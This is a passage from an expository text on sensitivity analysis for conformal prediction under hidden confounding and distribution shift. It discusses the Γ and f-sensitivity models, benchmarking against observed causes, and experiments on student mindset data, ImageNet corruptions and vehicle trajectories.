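This idea is most developed in causal inference. To know whether a treatment helped a particular person, we need the outcome that person would have had without it, which we can't observe. A model can predict this outcome from untreated people, but they may differ from treated people in unrecorded ways. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, give the example of a drug that doctors reserve for patients in critical condition without documenting that condition. Such an unrecorded cause of both treatment and outcome is called a hidden confounder, and it produces a conditional shift between the two groups.

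Jin, Ren and Candès use Zhiqiang Tan's model of confounding, which has one parameter, Γ ≥ 1. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, also knowing the hidden confounder can change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. They prove that under this model, for given characteristics, no outcome can be more than Γ times as likely in one group, treated or untreated, as in the other. So Γ limits the likelihood ratio at every point, whereas a bound on an f-divergence limits an average.

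The first of their two procedures adapts weighted conformal prediction. It gives low calibration scores the smallest weights that Γ allows and high scores the largest. If the recorded characteristics have no influence on who gets the treatment, the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores for the smallest k with

k / (k + Γ²(n+1−k)) ≥ 1 − α.

With 999 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score at Γ = 1, the 953rd at Γ = 1.5, the 973rd at Γ = 2 and the 988th at Γ = 3.

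The first procedure is cautious because it ignores the fact that the weights of a real population must average 1. The second procedure uses this fact and guarantees coverage with high confidence for the calibration sample at hand. In the same simple case, its level approaches 1 − α/Γ as the sample grows, which is 0.95 at Γ = 2.

For a treated person, the analyst computes an upper limit for the untreated outcome at each Γ. The Γ-value is a breakdown value, the smallest Γ at which the observed outcome no longer exceeds this limit and so no longer shows a benefit. Jin, Ren and Candès use the nesting argument to prove that, if the true confounding is Γ*, the probability that a person did not benefit and yet has a Γ-value above Γ* is at most α, apart from the error in estimating the probability of treatment.

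They applied the method to a dataset about a programme meant to change students' mindset towards learning. They calibrated on about 4,650 untreated students and tested on about 2,250 treated students. The table shows the share of treated students for whom the method found a benefit at α = 0.1, averaged over ten random splits.

| Confounding allowed for | First procedure | Second procedure |
|---|---|---|
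| Γ = 1 | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| Γ = 2 | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| Γ = 3 | 3.5% | 7.0% |

About 2% of the students had a Γ-value above 5 with the first procedure. The method found harm for 3.6% of the students at Γ = 1 and for at most about 1% at Γ = 2.

Jin, Ren and Candès describe the large Γ-values as strong evidence of a benefit, but the formal guarantee is weaker. It allows errors for 10% of all treated students, and the first procedure found a benefit for only 6.8% of them at Γ = 2, so all of these findings could be false without violating the guarantee. In the simulations where the effect varied between people, none of the findings that survived was false, but this doesn't establish that the same is true for the students. The paper leaves guarantees for a selected group of people to later work.

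Few papers have taken this approach. For *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation*, Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser (2025) searched several databases for work published since 2005 and kept eleven papers after filtering.

### Average instead of maximal confounding

A limit Γ that must hold for everyone is hard to defend when a hidden cause is extreme for a few people. Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, give an example in which half the population receives the treatment and the log-odds of treatment equal δ times a standard normal variable U. U is unbounded, so the odds are too, and no finite Γ is large enough.

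Their f-sensitivity model limits the average instead. For people with the same recorded characteristics, let R be the odds of treatment without knowledge of U, divided by the odds with it. The average of f(R) over treated people must be at most ρ, and so must the average of f(1/R) over untreated people. By the data-processing inequality, the f-divergence between the two groups' outcome distributions is then at most ρ. This bound defines the kind of ball used throughout robust conformal prediction. Ai and Ren point out that their method, which weights for the covariate shift and adds a radius for the conditional shift, fits the model exactly.

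The two limits can lead to quite different thresholds. Suppose one kind of outcome makes up 1% of treated cases and 5% of untreated cases, and all other outcomes are 4% less common among the untreated. A pointwise limit then requires Γ = 5, which means a level of at least 0.98 at α = 0.1. The total variation distance is 0.04, which gives a level of 0.94, and the KL divergence is 0.041, which gives 0.965.

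A finite average may still be too large to help. In the normal-variable example with KL divergence, the average is about 0.41 for δ = 1 and 1.21 for δ = 2. (The paper reports 0.2 and 0.6, half of what its integral gives.) A KL radius of 0.41 needs about 1,600 calibration cases before any finite threshold has the guarantee at α = 0.1.

A user who believes in a limit Γ should use it directly rather than convert it to a halved chi-square radius. For Γ = 2, the divergence can be as large as 0.25, and a radius of 0.25 requires a level of 0.985. With plenty of data, the pointwise limit itself requires only 0.95.

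### Benchmarking against an observed cause

A breakdown value persuades readers only if they can tell whether it is large, which is hard to do for a chi-square radius of 0.035. Sensitivity analysis began with a number that most readers could judge. As Jin, Ren and Zhou recount, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that a genetic factor would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer.

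Benchmarking gives it a scale. The analyst picks an input that they did observe, pretends that it is missing, and calculates the shift that its absence would cause. Suppose 20% of houses in the old city have a damp cellar, compared with 30% in the new one, and nothing else differs. If prices depend on the cellar in the same way in both cities, the shift in the scores is at most

(0.30 − 0.20)² / (2 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.031.

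The bank's conclusion has a breakdown radius of 0.035, so it would still hold if an unrecorded cause were as unevenly spread as damp cellars. It might not hold for a cause that rises from 20% to 31%, which gives a radius of 0.038. If other inputs differ too, the analyst compares houses that are alike in those inputs. The calculation needs only the new city's inputs, not its sale prices.

Using 0.031 allows for the worst possible effect of damp cellars on the model's errors. With labelled source data, the analyst can calculate the actual effect. Suppose errors of at least 50,000 euros occur for 9% of houses with a damp cellar and 3.4% of the others, or 4.5% overall. If 30% of houses have damp cellars, the overall share rises to 5.1%, still far from the 10% at which the conclusion fails. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first applies to a hidden cause as unevenly distributed as damp cellars,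 whatever its effect on the errors, and the second applies when its effect is also similar.

However, the unseen cause may be stronger than any observed one. People tend to record what they know to be important, which suggests the hidden cause is weaker, but some important things are hard to record, such as a patient's condition on admission. Several hidden causes can also act together. Five independent ones, each as uneven as the damp cellars, allow a divergence of 0.18 in the data.

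Hiding an input can also understate its importance if related inputs remain. A model trained without a patient's age may still have access to the fact that the patient is retired, whereas an unrecorded cause may have no such stand-in. No benchmark exists for a change without precedent in the source, such as a new definition of a disease. A benchmark therefore supports the claim that the conclusion would survive a hidden cause like the one tested, but it puts no upper limit on ρ*.

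A small randomised experiment could improve on setting Γ by assumption. Jin, Ren and Candès suggest using one to test for hidden confounding or to calibrate Γ, but they leave this as an open question.

### Maps of two parameters

A Lévy–Prokhorov ball has two parameters, ε and ρ, so the sweep is two-dimensional. Aolaritei and colleagues ran one on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photos with 182 classes. They calibrated on photos from the cameras that had supplied the training data and tested on photos from other cameras. They plotted coverage and average set size for ε from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 0.02. Coverage is 90% along a curve in this plot, where the sets contain about 7 classes on average. Coverage is too low below the curve, and the sets are needlessly large far above it.

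The map can't show how much of the shift was a small change in every score and how much was a large change in a few. The two parameters affect the prediction sets only through a single threshold, which is the quantile at level 0.9 + ρ, plus ε. For a given calibration sample, all pairs with the same threshold give the same sets and the same coverage, so a larger ε can make up for a smaller ρ. Every pair on the 90% curve gives the same threshold, the target's own 90% quantile.

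*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (August 2026) includes similar maps in its comparison of two ways to allow for sampling error. Conformal prediction raises the quantile level, while robust optimisation keeps the level and adds a fixed distance to the quantile. Without any shift, the conformal correction works for every distribution. The distance that robust optimisation needs for its guarantee depends on a lower bound on the density of the scores, which is seldom known, and in large samples it is never smaller than the conformal correction. The advantage of robust optimisation is that its threshold is finite even with very few scores.

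To compare methods under shift, the study calibrated on 1,000 clean ImageNet images and tested on corrupted versions of 49,000 others. The aim was at least 90% coverage in at least 90% of repeated calibration samples. The study set η, the distance that every score may move, to 0.002 and ρ to 0.02 so that the method of Aolaritei and colleagues reached 90% average coverage under the mildest corruption. Methods without ρ used η = 0.008. The table shows the results for mild motion blur over 200 trials.

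| Method | Average coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Median classes per set | Trials in which the sets held all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for shift | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Conformal, η only | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Robust optimisation, η only | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Aolaritei and colleagues, η and ρ | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Conformal, η and ρ | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
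| Robust optimisation, η and ρ | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

The method of Aolaritei and colleagues guarantees coverage only on average over calibration samples, so its 74.5% coverage does not contradict its theorem. Robust optimisation did badly because the score, 1 minus the probability of the true label, cannot exceed 1. When the quantile is close to 1, adding a fixed amount pushes the threshold above 1, and every class enters the set. The 0.02 added for sampling error was chosen based on earlier trials, and according to the study, a distance chosen this way carries no guarantee.

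Its map for the next level of corruption shows the sets growing steeply with η and slowly with ρ. That suggests increasing ρ rather than η, but the better choice depends on the score. In a second task, predicting a vehicle's position six seconds ahead, the score was a distance in metres with no upper limit. Every (η, ρ) pair that just reached the coverage target in that task gave nearly the same margin, 30 to 31 metres.

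In another case from the vehicle data, the assumed allowance was too small but coverage still held. The study calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that were turning, with η = 8 metres and no ρ. The 90th percentile of the error was 20.2 metres for vehicles driving straight and 29.7 metres for those turning. Some errors must therefore have moved by at least 9.5 metres, more than the assumed 8, so the theorem did not apply. Average coverage with the conformal correction was still 91.8%, because the correction for sampling error added almost 3 metres.

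Both studies used labels from the shifted test data to find the parameters that gave valid coverage. A user has no such labels before deployment, but can still map the set sizes and mark the pairs for which a conclusion holds, which takes only the model, the calibration data and the new inputs. The user can't draw the 90% curve without labels, and the published curves don't guarantee coverage in any later population. *A Unified Perspective* lists estimating the allowance from data, with the estimation error included in the guarantee, as an open problem.
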